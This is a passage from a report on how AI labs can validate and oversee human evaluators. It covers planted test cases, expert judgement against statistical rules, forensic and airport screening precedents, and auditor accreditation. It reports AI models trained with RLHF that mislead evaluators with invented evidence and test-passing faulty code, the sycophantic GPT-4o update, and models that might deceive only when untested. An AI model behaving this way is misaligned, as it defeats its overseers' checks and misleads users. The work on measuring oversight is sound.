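Suppose a rater reads 5,000 short transcripts a month, and 0.5% of the real ones contain a failure. If the lab replaces 100 of them with planted failures, she will see about 25 natural failures and 100 planted ones, so the base rate rises to about 2.5%.

If an evaluator catches 70 of 100 failures planted by the lab, her hit rate on such failures is probably between 60% and 78%. But failures are now five times as common as before, which may make her more alert than usual. Four out of five are planted, so she may also have learned what kinds of failures the lab tends to plant.

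Planted failures also make her flags look more reliable. With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 64% of all her flags would be right, but only 26% of those on real transcripts. The lab has to exclude the planted cases when deciding how seriously to take a flag.

Planting fewer failures disturbs the work less but takes longer:

| Planted per month | Base rate | Share of failures that are planted | Months to reach 100 |
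|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 17% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 29% | 10 |
| 25 | 1.0% | 50% | 4 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 80% | 1 |

For most purposes, 10 test cases per rater each month seems a sensible start. This keeps the base rate close to its natural level, and a team of ten raters would still produce 100 results a month, enough to notice a problem affecting the whole team but not to rank its members. Evans and colleagues accepted a larger change in the base rate, from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing a test case.

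Making test cases realistic takes more work than the arithmetic. Houston's analysts noticed handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, bullets that looked too clean, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold it. Some recognized a gun from the center's collection. Others saw several kits with consecutive case numbers, or found that a nearby colleague had the same sample. A rater might similarly notice that a transcript has no typing errors, lacks the usual record of the user's settings, or reads like the output of an older model.

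The center improved its tests by using drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. An AI lab's equivalent is a stock of confirmed failures from real use of the current model, with personal details changed. The lab should add these to the queue in the normal way and at irregular times, and should give different ones to colleagues who talk to each other. It can also plant sound answers prepared by the same method. If a rater flags those more often than unaltered sound answers from real use, she is probably detecting signs of the preparation rather than failures.

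Planted cases can also contaminate other records. Houston keeps its mock evidence out of the national ballistics database, and Evans and colleagues blocked their test mammograms from any official report. An AI lab needs a hidden label on planted transcripts so it can remove them from its incident counts and training data.

### Feedback and fair treatment

Raters should know that some cases are secret tests, but not which ones. Evans and colleagues had the radiologists' written consent, and Houston's analysts knew about the program. However, some people will start hunting for the tests once they know. Houston made use of this by giving a gift card to anyone who correctly identified a test and explained how, and charging $1 for a wrong guess. The explanations helped the quality division make better tests, although Hundl and colleagues say the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the program.

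Raters will want to know how they did, but immediate feedback on every case could make them less willing to flag anything. A monthly summary, with a few missed failures to study, is probably safer. The evidence for this is thin, because the review by Caruso and colleagues includes only one publication with results on summary feedback. Summaries can also make people flag too much. In one mammogram experiment described in the review, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a cancer.

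A handful of secret test cases is too few to justify a decision about someone's job. Each radiologist in the hospital study saw about eight test cases, and perhaps four of those contained cancer. A rater who catches 80% of failures has an 18% chance of missing at least two out of four. Raters also need a way to challenge the answer key. An analyst in Houston once reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a test sample that the quality division expected to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the division had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

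Hundl and colleagues estimate that a forensic laboratory needs at least two people working full time to run such a program. A small AI lab may do better to check a random sample of unflagged transcripts, which needs no deception, and save secret cases for failures too rare to turn up in a sample.

### When a validation expires

Even a rater who stays just as careful can become less accurate when the model changes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgments of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The table shows how often they approved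 wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators did not put less effort into checking the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs. But the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and their faulty programs often passed the few checks that evaluators wrote.

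Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged part of this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They examined the code and found that training had cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The software that assigned rewards did not see the texts. The models therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When the researchers fixed these problems in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

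The critique makes the study much weaker evidence about what normal training does. But the critics did not repeat the human tests, so they did not overturn the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers from the changed models. That finding is the relevant one for a lab deciding how long to trust a validation, whether the model changed because of sensible training or a mistake. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training on feedback raised both satisfaction ratings and misleading language, though it did not measure whether people became worse at spotting errors. One expert, Annotator 3, stopped recognizing AI-written articles when a newer model wrote them, which shows that a single model release can be enough to make a validation out of date.

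A validation should therefore name the model, the kinds of failure and the working conditions it covers, and lapse when any of them changes substantially. These events should trigger a retest:

| Event | What the lab should do |
|---|---|
| A new model or major update | Give a blind test with failures from that model before relying on the rater's verdicts about it |
| Training on the rater's own approvals | Test her on new failures that other people have confirmed |
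| A new kind of failure to look for | Test that kind separately |
| New instructions, tools or time limits | Repeat a short blind test under the new conditions |
| An unexplained change in how often she flags | Check a sample of her unflagged transcripts |
| A poor run on secret test cases | Give a full blind test |
| A year without any of these | Give a full blind test anyway |

The one-year limit is a convention taken from accredited forensic laboratories, which take proficiency tests every year. It is not based on measurements of how long this skill lasts.

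The lab has to define a poor run in advance. If a rater's validated hit rate is 80% and the lab reviews her after every 50 planted failures, it could order a retest when she catches 33 or fewer. A rater whose hit rate was still 80% would score that low only 1.4% of the time, while one whose hit rate had fallen to 60% would do so 84% of the time. Over 12 reviews, however, a rater still at 80% would have a 16% chance of at least one poor run, so a poor run should lead to a retest and not a penalty.

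At 10 planted failures a month, collecting those 50 cases would take five months. A lab that waited for them after releasing a new model could rely for those five months on an evaluator who no longer notices the model's failures.

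## Expert judgement and statistical rules

Even if a lab confirms that an evaluator has a real, current skill, she may add nothing because its automated checks may already catch every failure she finds. Her judgment matters most when it conflicts with test scores, for example when she thinks a new model flatters its users but every score looks good. The lab then has to decide which to rely on. Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1920s by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas have usually done as well or better.

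### Experts against formulas

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces research comparing expert judgement with statistical rules to a 1928 study of 3,000 prisoners on parole in Illinois. A sociologist named Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and previous offenses, and counted the favorable ones. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

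In another study, in 1943, counselors predicted college freshmen's grades. They saw test results, interview notes and an eight-page form, and met each student. A formula that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counselors did, and men's grades better.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing expert judgement with statistical rules in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" means that a person weighs the evidence in their head, while a statistical rule combines it the same way every time. In every study, the rule was at least as accurate as the experts. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust brought this research to a wider scientific audience with a 1989 article in *Science*.

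A later meta-analysis by William Grove and others covered 136 studies, with predictions ranging from medical diagnoses to bankruptcies. It counted one method as clearly better if its lead was at least as large as the gap between 60% and 50% correct. The rules were clearly better in 64 studies and the experts in 8, while the other 64 were roughly ties. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the rule used, and more. Their training and experience made little difference to how well they did compared with the rule. A 2006 meta-analysis covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners. In its most rigorous sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

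Grove and Meehl expected individual clinicians to reply that these results didn't apply to them. They answered that if only one or two clinicians in 100 beat the formula, anyone who claims to be one of them needs a track record to prove it. Even those one or two may just have been lucky, since nobody had retested them. An evaluator who says she sees what the metrics miss needs the same kind of evidence.

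### Where experts hold their own

The eight studies in which experts did better than statistical rules had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to luck and to the experts' extra information. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes some medical exceptions that support the second explanation. In one, a critical care specialist did better than a scoring system, but had also examined the patients and taken their histories.

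*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies that compared doctors with diagnostic rules, with 46 comparisons between them. The rules missed fewer cases of disease than the doctors in only two comparisons, and they raised more false alarms in both. In 36 comparisons, the rules and the doctors missed similar shares of cases, although the rules raised fewer false alarms in nine of these. In the remaining eight, the rules missed more cases. Most of the studies had weaknesses, but one of the most common would have favored the rules.

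The doctors in these studies had usually seen the patients, and in 33 of the comparisons they had also recorded their observations in a structured way. That may have made their judgment better than in ordinary practice.

Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences came from thresholds. In one study of 8,138 patients with a possible blood clot in the lung, a rule caught 96% of the clots and doctors caught 71%, but the rule's false-alarm rate was 75%, compared with 31% for the doctors. The formula for discrimination gives a d′ of 1.08 for the rule and 1.05 for the doctors, so they were almost equally good at telling patients with clots from those without. An AI lab could misjudge an evaluator in the same way if it compared only how many failures she and an automated check catch. If she catches more, the lab should lower the check's threshold until both have the same false-alarm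 rate, and then compare how many failures each catches.

### Why rules usually win

One reason formulas can be more accurate than experts is that they always judge the same case the same way, while people often judge it differently on different days. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, built a formula to imitate each clinician and tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no information that the clinicians lacked, so their advantage probably came from applying the clinicians' own habits consistently.

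People also give too much weight to some evidence and too little to the rest. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects. None of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with what the prisoners did in the following year. A formula using three facts that the interviewers also had (type of offense, number of convictions and violations of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is still poor. Even a formula that weights every fact equally often does remarkably well, provided each fact counts in the right direction.

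The third reason is feedback. A psychologist who makes a prognosis rarely checks on the patient years later, and may misremember the prediction. A lab can routinely compare a formula's predictions with the results and adjust the weights.

Statistical rules also have requirements that AI labs may not be able to meet. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) lists a suitable set of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar past cases, a benefit that justifies the expense, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. A lab that wants to predict which transcripts contain invented citations can meet these requirements fairly well, because it has thousands of transcripts and can look up the citations. Predicting which model updates will go badly is much harder, because a lab may release only a handful of major updates a year, each different from the last.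 The lab could still agree on a simple rule in advance, such as giving equal weight to five test scores, but it couldn't be sure that those scores covered the next problem.

### Noticing evidence and combining it

The research mostly shows that experts are bad at combining evidence informally, not that they are bad at noticing it. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal. They rated nine features of each slide and its overall severity. The overall rating was almost unrelated to how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings modestly predicted survival, so the pathologists had noticed useful information that their overall ratings failed to capture.

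A statistical rule can work even when its inputs are very subjective impressions. In 1941, Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings, some as speculative as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Across all 343 patients, this scale was right about 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists' overall prognoses, even though those prognoses may have influenced the people judging the outcomes.

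A lab can treat an evaluator's impression as one more input to a statistical rule. Dawes and colleagues recommend this for judgments that an expert can't break down any further, since the data will show whether they have predictive value. The evaluator might rate each model from 1 to 5 on how readily it gives in to users, how well it admits uncertainty and how odd it seems overall. She should rate the models before seeing the automated scores, or her ratings may just repeat them. If her oddness rating predicts later problems, the rule can give it weight even though nobody knows what she is reacting to.

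Showing the evaluator the rule's verdict and letting her correct it has worked badly in the few settings where researchers have tried it. In one experiment, people had to say which of two baseball players had won an award, and they knew that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they departed from the rule more often. Both groups would have done better by following it every time.

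Some evidence supports another way of combining the two, which is to average them. A business study that Dawes and colleagues cite recommended giving equal weight to a model's forecast and a manager's, because the managers had information that the model lacked. Averaging limits how much either forecast can shift the result.

### Broken legs

Sometimes a person should overrule a formula. In Meehl's best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but someone knows that he has just broken his leg. The broken leg justifies overruling the formula because it is easy to verify, almost settles the question, and is too rare for anyone to have accounted for it.

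Suppose an automated test finds almost no flattery in 2,000 conversations. An evaluator notices that a logging fault cut off each conversation after the first reply, while the model usually starts to flatter people later on. This is a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding the statistical rule, because a colleague can confirm it in minutes and it makes the test result worthless. The 
impression that "this model has a strange personality" may be true and important, but it isn't a broken leg, because nobody can check it quickly and it doesn't settle whether the model is safe to release.

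Experts tend to see too many exceptions ("broken legs") to statistical rules. Dawes found that his psychology department at the University of Oregon could have used grades and test scores to eliminate 55% of its graduate applicants without losing anyone the admissions committee accepted. Before relying on such a cutoff, he tested it on the next year's applicants. He told his colleagues that they would see only people above it, but secretly included anyone below it who seemed to him to have some special strength. His colleagues rated none of these people highly enough to have a chance of admission, because applicants above the cutoff had similar strengths. Some of them might still have become excellent psychologists, since the test showed only that the committee would have rejected them.

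A lab can let evaluators overrule an automated result if they name a fact that someone else can verify. It should also record how often each evaluator's overrides turn out to be justified. If most of them aren't, the evaluator is probably mistaking ordinary oddities for good reasons to overrule the result.

### When to trust an evaluator's intuition

An evaluator may be unable to name any such fact and still be right. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. When they wrote together, they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their view, skilled intuition is a form of recognition. The situation has to contain cues that are reliably related to the truth, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them.

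Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and worked out which signs they were using. Some of the signs weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those seen in adults with infections. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program. An AI lab could interview an evaluator in the same way, asking about particular transcripts instead of general rules.

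People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, a red-teamer who suspects that a model flatters users may ask leading questions that would draw flattery from almost any model, and become surer of her intuition each time.

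How well AI evaluation meets the two conditions depends on the task:

| What the evaluator judges | Reliable cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a citation is invented | Often | Within minutes, if she looks it up |
| Whether code cheats on its tests | Often | Within hours, if someone inspects and reruns it |
| Whether an answer flatters the user | Sometimes, but they differ between models | Rare, unless the lab provides it |
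| Whether a model will harm users over several months | Unclear | Late, and mixed up with other causes |
| Whether a model deceives people only when it isn't being tested | Possibly none in the test | Perhaps never |

Intuition therefore deserves the most trust for tasks near the top of the table, where automated checks are also easiest to build. Toward the bottom, a lab needs human judgment more but has less reason to think that experience has improved it. Good cues can also stop working when the model changes, as happened to Annotator 3 with AI-written articles. A lab can help by giving evaluators practice cases and telling them the answers soon afterward, at least for the tasks in the middle.

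Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can be expert at one part of their job and not at another. Financial auditors, for instance, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much less good at recognizing signs of fraud. Neither the auditors nor the people who hire them can easily see where the skill ends, and the auditors' confidence is a poor guide to it. An AI auditor with an excellent record of finding faulty code may feel just as sure when judging a model's honesty, despite having much less reason to be.

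### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known conflict between evaluators' impressions and automated measures took place at OpenAI. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model then running ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

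The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model for good answers during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so their ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

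Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as math and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behavior felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy.

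OpenAI chose the good results over these subjective warnings and launched the model. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On May 2, OpenAI said that the launch was the wrong decision and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early.

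None of the metrics measured sycophancy, so they didn't contradict the testers, and this case doesn't show that labs should trust experienced testers over metrics. The user trials were misleading on this point, since people who enjoy flattery tend to approve of a flattering model. Like the doctors who had examined their patients, the testers may have noticed something that the metrics didn't cover. That is a good reason to have people talk to a model before its release.

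The episode is much weaker evidence that these testers had a special skill. "Slightly off" didn't identify the problem, and some of the concern was about tone, which may or may not have been an early sign of sycophancy. OpenAI also wrote its account a week after the launch, when the outcome was known, and didn't give the number of testers who were uneasy. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but the account doesn't describe how the testers had felt about the others, so their false-alarm rate can't be estimated from this one success.

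Besides launching or withholding the update, OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and spent a few days turning the complaint into a test. For example, staff could have counted how often the old and new models agreed with a user's mistaken opinion. The testers might not have pointed staff directly to sycophancy, but it was a known risk and an obvious thing to test for.

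### Testing whether an evaluator adds anything

A lab can measure its testers' false alarm rate by occasionally giving them a sham update, which is the current model under a new name. If a third of them say it feels slightly off, the lab knows that this remark is weak evidence of a real problem. The lab can also have them try candidate versions that never reach the public, since there are many more of these than launches and some will have known faults.

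Good results on such tests still don't show that an evaluator adds anything to the automated checks. Take the evaluator who caught 40 of 50 failures and wrongly flagged 5 of 50 sound answers, so that a failure was eight times as likely to draw a flag. Suppose the lab runs its automated checks on the same items and divides up her results:

| | Failures she flagged | Sound answers she flagged |
|---|---|---|
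| Items that the checks flagged | 38 of 40 | 1 of 5 |
| Items that the checks passed | 2 of 10 | 4 of 45 |
| All items | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Among the items that the checks passed, she flagged 20% of the failures and about 9% of the sound answers. Her likelihood ratio on these items is only about 2, and with so few of them the true ratio could easily be 1. Most of her apparent skill is in catching failures that the lab would have found without her.

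With more cases, the lab can compare predictions made with and without her judgement. For each case, it records the automated scores and the probability of failure she gives before seeing those scores. Using half of the cases, it fits one formula that predicts failures from the scores alone and another that also uses her probability. It then compares the two formulas' Brier scores on the other half. If including her probability doesn't improve the predictions, she has added nothing the lab can measure. The lab should also fit a formula that uses an ordinary colleague's probability instead of hers. If that formula predicts equally well, the lab needs a second opinion, but not necessarily hers.

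An evaluator can be less accurate than the software overall and still improve its predictions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this. The test pairs cases that look nearly identical to the software, then repeatedly swaps the evaluator's two judgments in a random half of the pairs and recalculates her accuracy. If her real judgments are more accurate than almost all the swapped versions, she must be using information that the software doesn't have.

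Suppose a lab finds 20 pairs of transcripts with matching automated scores, where one transcript in each pair contains a failure, the other is sound, and the evaluator flagged exactly one of them. If she flagged the right one in 16 pairs, choosing at random within each pair would do as well only about 0.6% of the time. The automated scores can't explain her success, because they are the same for both transcripts. The matching has to be close, because if the failures have slightly worse scores than their partners, she could succeed just by picking up on what the automated scores already capture.

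Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive system. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the doctors' decisions still contained information that the score lacked. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy might have replaced the doctors with the score and lost that information. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) applies a harder test to similar patients. It sorts them into seven groups, within which no algorithm from a class of simple algorithms can tell patients apart, and then tests whether the doctors can.

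*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) reports that people were not more accurate than algorithms on average, but they were on particular kinds of cases that the researchers could identify in advance. A lab that finds such cases can send them to the evaluator and leave the rest to software.

These results may not carry over to a rater who reads transcripts. The doctors could talk to their patients, while the score used only nine recorded facts. A rater and an AI judge read the same words, so the rater's only advantage is in understanding them better, and a new judge may remove it. Someone who has used a model for a week has a more lasting advantage, because they have seen conversations the judge hasn't, at least until the lab gives the judge those conversations.

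### How much weight to give a flag

Once a lab has measured what an evaluator adds, it can multiply the prior odds of a problem by her likelihood ratio and decide how to act on her warning. It has to use the ratio measured on cases that look good on the automated measures, because otherwise it counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose 2% of updates with good metrics have a serious problem. A tester flags 60% of the bad updates and 20% of the sound ones as feeling off, so the likelihood ratio of her flag is 3. A flag from her raises the odds of a serious problem from 1:49 to 3:49, a chance of about 5.8%. If she raises no concern, the chance falls to about 1%.

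Whether 5.8% is high enough to delay a launch depends on the costs. Say that a delay long enough to find and fix any problem costs $1 million, and launching a bad update costs $10 million. Delaying is then better than launching at once only if the chance of a problem is above 10%, so her flag isn't enough. But the lab could also spend $100,000 on an investigation that detects 80% of real problems and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound updates, and delay only if it finds something. The expected costs are:

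| | She flags the update | She doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | $577,000 | $101,000 |
| Investigate first | $309,000 | $178,000 |
| Delay | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Her flag makes the investigation worthwhile, and without it the lab should launch. If the investigation finds a problem, the chance that the problem is real rises to about 49% and the lab should delay. If it finds nothing, the chance drops to about 1.3%.

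When the potential harm is greater, weaker evidence can justify a delay. If a bad launch would cost $50 million, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above 2%, so even a weak flag is enough to change the decision. The flag is no more accurate, but the lab has more to lose by ignoring it. Some harms, such as a model encouraging a person in crisis to hurt themselves, are hard to express in dollars, so the lab should decide roughly how to weigh them before anyone is under pressure to launch.

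A second tester's flag adds a lot of evidence if she reached it independently. If each flag has a likelihood ratio of 3, two independent flags raise the chance of a problem from about 2% to about 16%. If the second tester had already heard the first one's doubts, her agreement may add almost nothing. Testers should therefore write down their impressions before they discuss them.

Most labs have never measured their testers' likelihood ratios, so they have to act on flags of unknown value. In this example, delaying is better than launching at once only if the flag's ratio is above about 5.4, and a lab has no good reason to assume a ratio that high for an untested person. Investigating first is much easier to justify, because compared with launching at once it costs only about $5,000 more on average if the flag is worthless (a ratio of 1) and saves about $268,000 if the ratio is 3.

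That reasoning works for an occasional flag, but a tester who is uneasy about every update would trigger an investigation each time. The lab should therefore ask her for the conversations behind each flag, limit the time it spends investigating, and record what it finds. After a few dozen flags, including some on sham updates, it will have a rough estimate of her likelihood ratio instead of a guess.

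## Credentials and oversight of evaluators

Measuring how useful an evaluator's warnings are can take dozens of recorded warnings, so a lab that needs an evaluator next month will find it much easier to look for a certificate. A certificate can show that the evaluator passed an exam, knows the accepted procedures and has agreed to a code of ethics. It is evidence of skill at spotting failures only if the issuer measured that skill before awarding it.

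### Forensic examiners and the PCAST report

Forensic science has long had certificates, accredited laboratories and examiners with decades of experience. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) considered whether these were enough. It reviewed methods for deciding whether two samples, such as fingerprints, bullets, hairs or bite marks, have the same source. Many of these methods are subjective, meaning they depend heavily on the examiner's judgment. Nobody can inspect each step of such a judgment, so PCAST treated it as a "black box". To measure its accuracy, researchers have to give many examiners many samples of known origin and count the errors.

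PCAST asked both whether a method works in general and whether a particular examiner can apply it. It concluded that only test results can establish either, and that experience, certification, accreditation, standard procedures and agreement among practitioners cannot replace them. According to PCAST, even proficiency tests, which check individual examiners, can't establish that a method works.

The FBI's hair examiners show why evaluators need oversight. In 2002, the agency used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners could not tell apart under a microscope, and 11% of these matches came from different people. (This is not the false-alarm rate, which is how often examiners match hairs that come from different people.) A later review covered more than 3,000 criminal cases. Its first results showed that FBI examiners gave scientifically invalid testimony in over 95% of the cases where their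 testimony helped to incriminate a defendant.

Many practitioners objected to the report. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama to dispute its logic, and the Justice Department said PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) answered comments from 26 organizations and individuals. It considered more than 400 papers they had cited, most of which it had already reviewed. The Justice Department eventually said it had no further studies to offer.

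Many of the forensic organizations accepted that tests were useful but argued that other evidence, such as research on how much fingerprints vary, could also establish a method's validity. According to PCAST, none identified an alternative that could. Specialists in hair comparison acknowledged that nobody knew their error rate but denied that this made their field less scientific. PCAST replied that the missing error rate was the central issue. Fingerprint specialists compared their work to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience when studies are lacking. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, while the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods.

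The fingerprint specialists also worried that spending limited research money on counting errors could leave too little for studying how examiners reach their decisions, research that might lead to more objective methods. PCAST largely agreed for fingerprints, where good studies of accuracy already existed, but not for untested methods.

Test design was also disputed. PCAST found only one well-designed study of whether examiners can match a bullet or cartridge case to a particular gun, and its results were compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 2.2%, or 1 in 46. Some older studies always included the right gun among the options, and they underestimated false alarms and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100. An exam for AI auditors could similarly underestimate false alarms if every model in it had a flaw.

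An evaluator who says she can sense when a model is being deceptive is using a subjective method, and perhaps one that nobody else uses. If so, researchers can't test the method on many examiners, and her claim rests entirely on her own results. PCAST was concerned with evidence in court, but it accepted that police investigators may also follow less certain leads. A lab can likewise investigate an untested evaluator's hunch, while demanding much better evidence before it lets her clear a model for release.

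### The airport behavior-detection program

The U.S. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) built a national program around a skill it had not tested. Its behavior detection officers watched airport passengers, typically for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers with enough points faced a search and questioning, and officers called the police on those who then earned more. A trial in 2003 and 2004 examined only whether the program was practical to run. TSA began the national rollout in fiscal year 2007 and had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports by 2012. It had spent about $900 million on the program by 2013, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published its review, *Aviation Security*.

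The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent agency, published a validation study in 2011, about four years after the rollout began. The department reported that the officers' method was 4 to 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition of "high-risk". One definition included any passenger the police arrested.

GAO found that the comparison was unfair. The officers knew which passengers came from the random sample, so they may have searched those passengers less thoroughly. Passengers whom the officers had picked out already had points, so they needed fewer more before an officer called the police. This made them more likely to be arrested whatever they had done. Some officers also didn't follow the rules for random selection. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind.

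Records of ordinary work also raised doubts. Officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work, and the airport where they worked explained more of the variation than their experience or education did. At 49 airports over two years, the officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening, of whom 365 (0.6%) were arrested. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. TSA sent teams to check that officers followed procedure, but the teams were not designed to test whether officers interpreted the same behavior the same way.

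Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the program's funding and called part of its statistical analysis misleading. GAO replied that it had first repeated the study's calculations. TSA ended the program in fiscal year 2017. It had cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and sent GAO 178 sources to support the remaining signs. GAO found that only three of these sources were valid evidence, and they supported eight of the 36 signs.

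None of this proves that the officers lacked skill. GAO concluded that the 2011 data could not show whether they had it. Terrorists are so rare among passengers that ordinary records could hardly have revealed the officers' hit rate. TSA could have learned more from a controlled test in which volunteers tried to carry forbidden items past the officers. An AI lab has less excuse for skipping such a test, because planting failures in transcripts is much easier than staging smuggling attempts in an airport.

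### Proposals for accrediting AI auditors

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) distinguishes certification, which recognizes a person's competence, from accreditation, which assesses an organization. The report, for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who know AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that people who audit AI need technical and legal knowledge and experience in managing risk. They disagreed about how to apply these requirements and who should award the certificates, and they did not expect certificates alone to solve the field's problems.

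Groves and colleagues recommend dividing certification into tracks by specialty. This fits the evidence from lie detection and face recognition that skill is often narrow. But an auditor could pass a finance track because she understands finance and still miss a subtle failure in a financial chatbot.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed system. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in areas such as alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Organizations could earn accreditation through their certified staff and quality management systems. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who know this work well but whose employers could gain business from more auditing.

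An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the system. Brundage and colleagues model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise financial auditors. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, impose fines and revoke credentials.

As described, these credentials would depend on knowledge, skills and familiarity with professional standards, not on a measured rate of catching failures. Two other ideas in the proposal come closer to measuring performance. Researchers could check whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and the oversight body could have a separate auditor with the same access repeat an audit, which is called re-performance.

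Agreement between auditors, like agreement between raters, is weak evidence of accuracy because people can make the same mistakes. This also limits the value of re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats the audit. In the earlier example, 20% of models had a hidden flaw, and a model still had a 12% chance of having one after an auditor with a 50% hit rate found nothing. If a second auditor with the same error rates also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 7%, provided that the two auditors' mistakes are independent. If both took the same course, use the same tools and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 12%.

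The second auditor should therefore use different methods where possible and should not know what the first one concluded. The oversight body should choose which audits to repeat at random, including those that found nothing, and it would need to repeat many. If ten repeat audits of models that an auditor cleared find no missed flaws, and the repeat audits never miss anything, up to 26% of the models she clears could still be flawed (the 95% upper confidence bound, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

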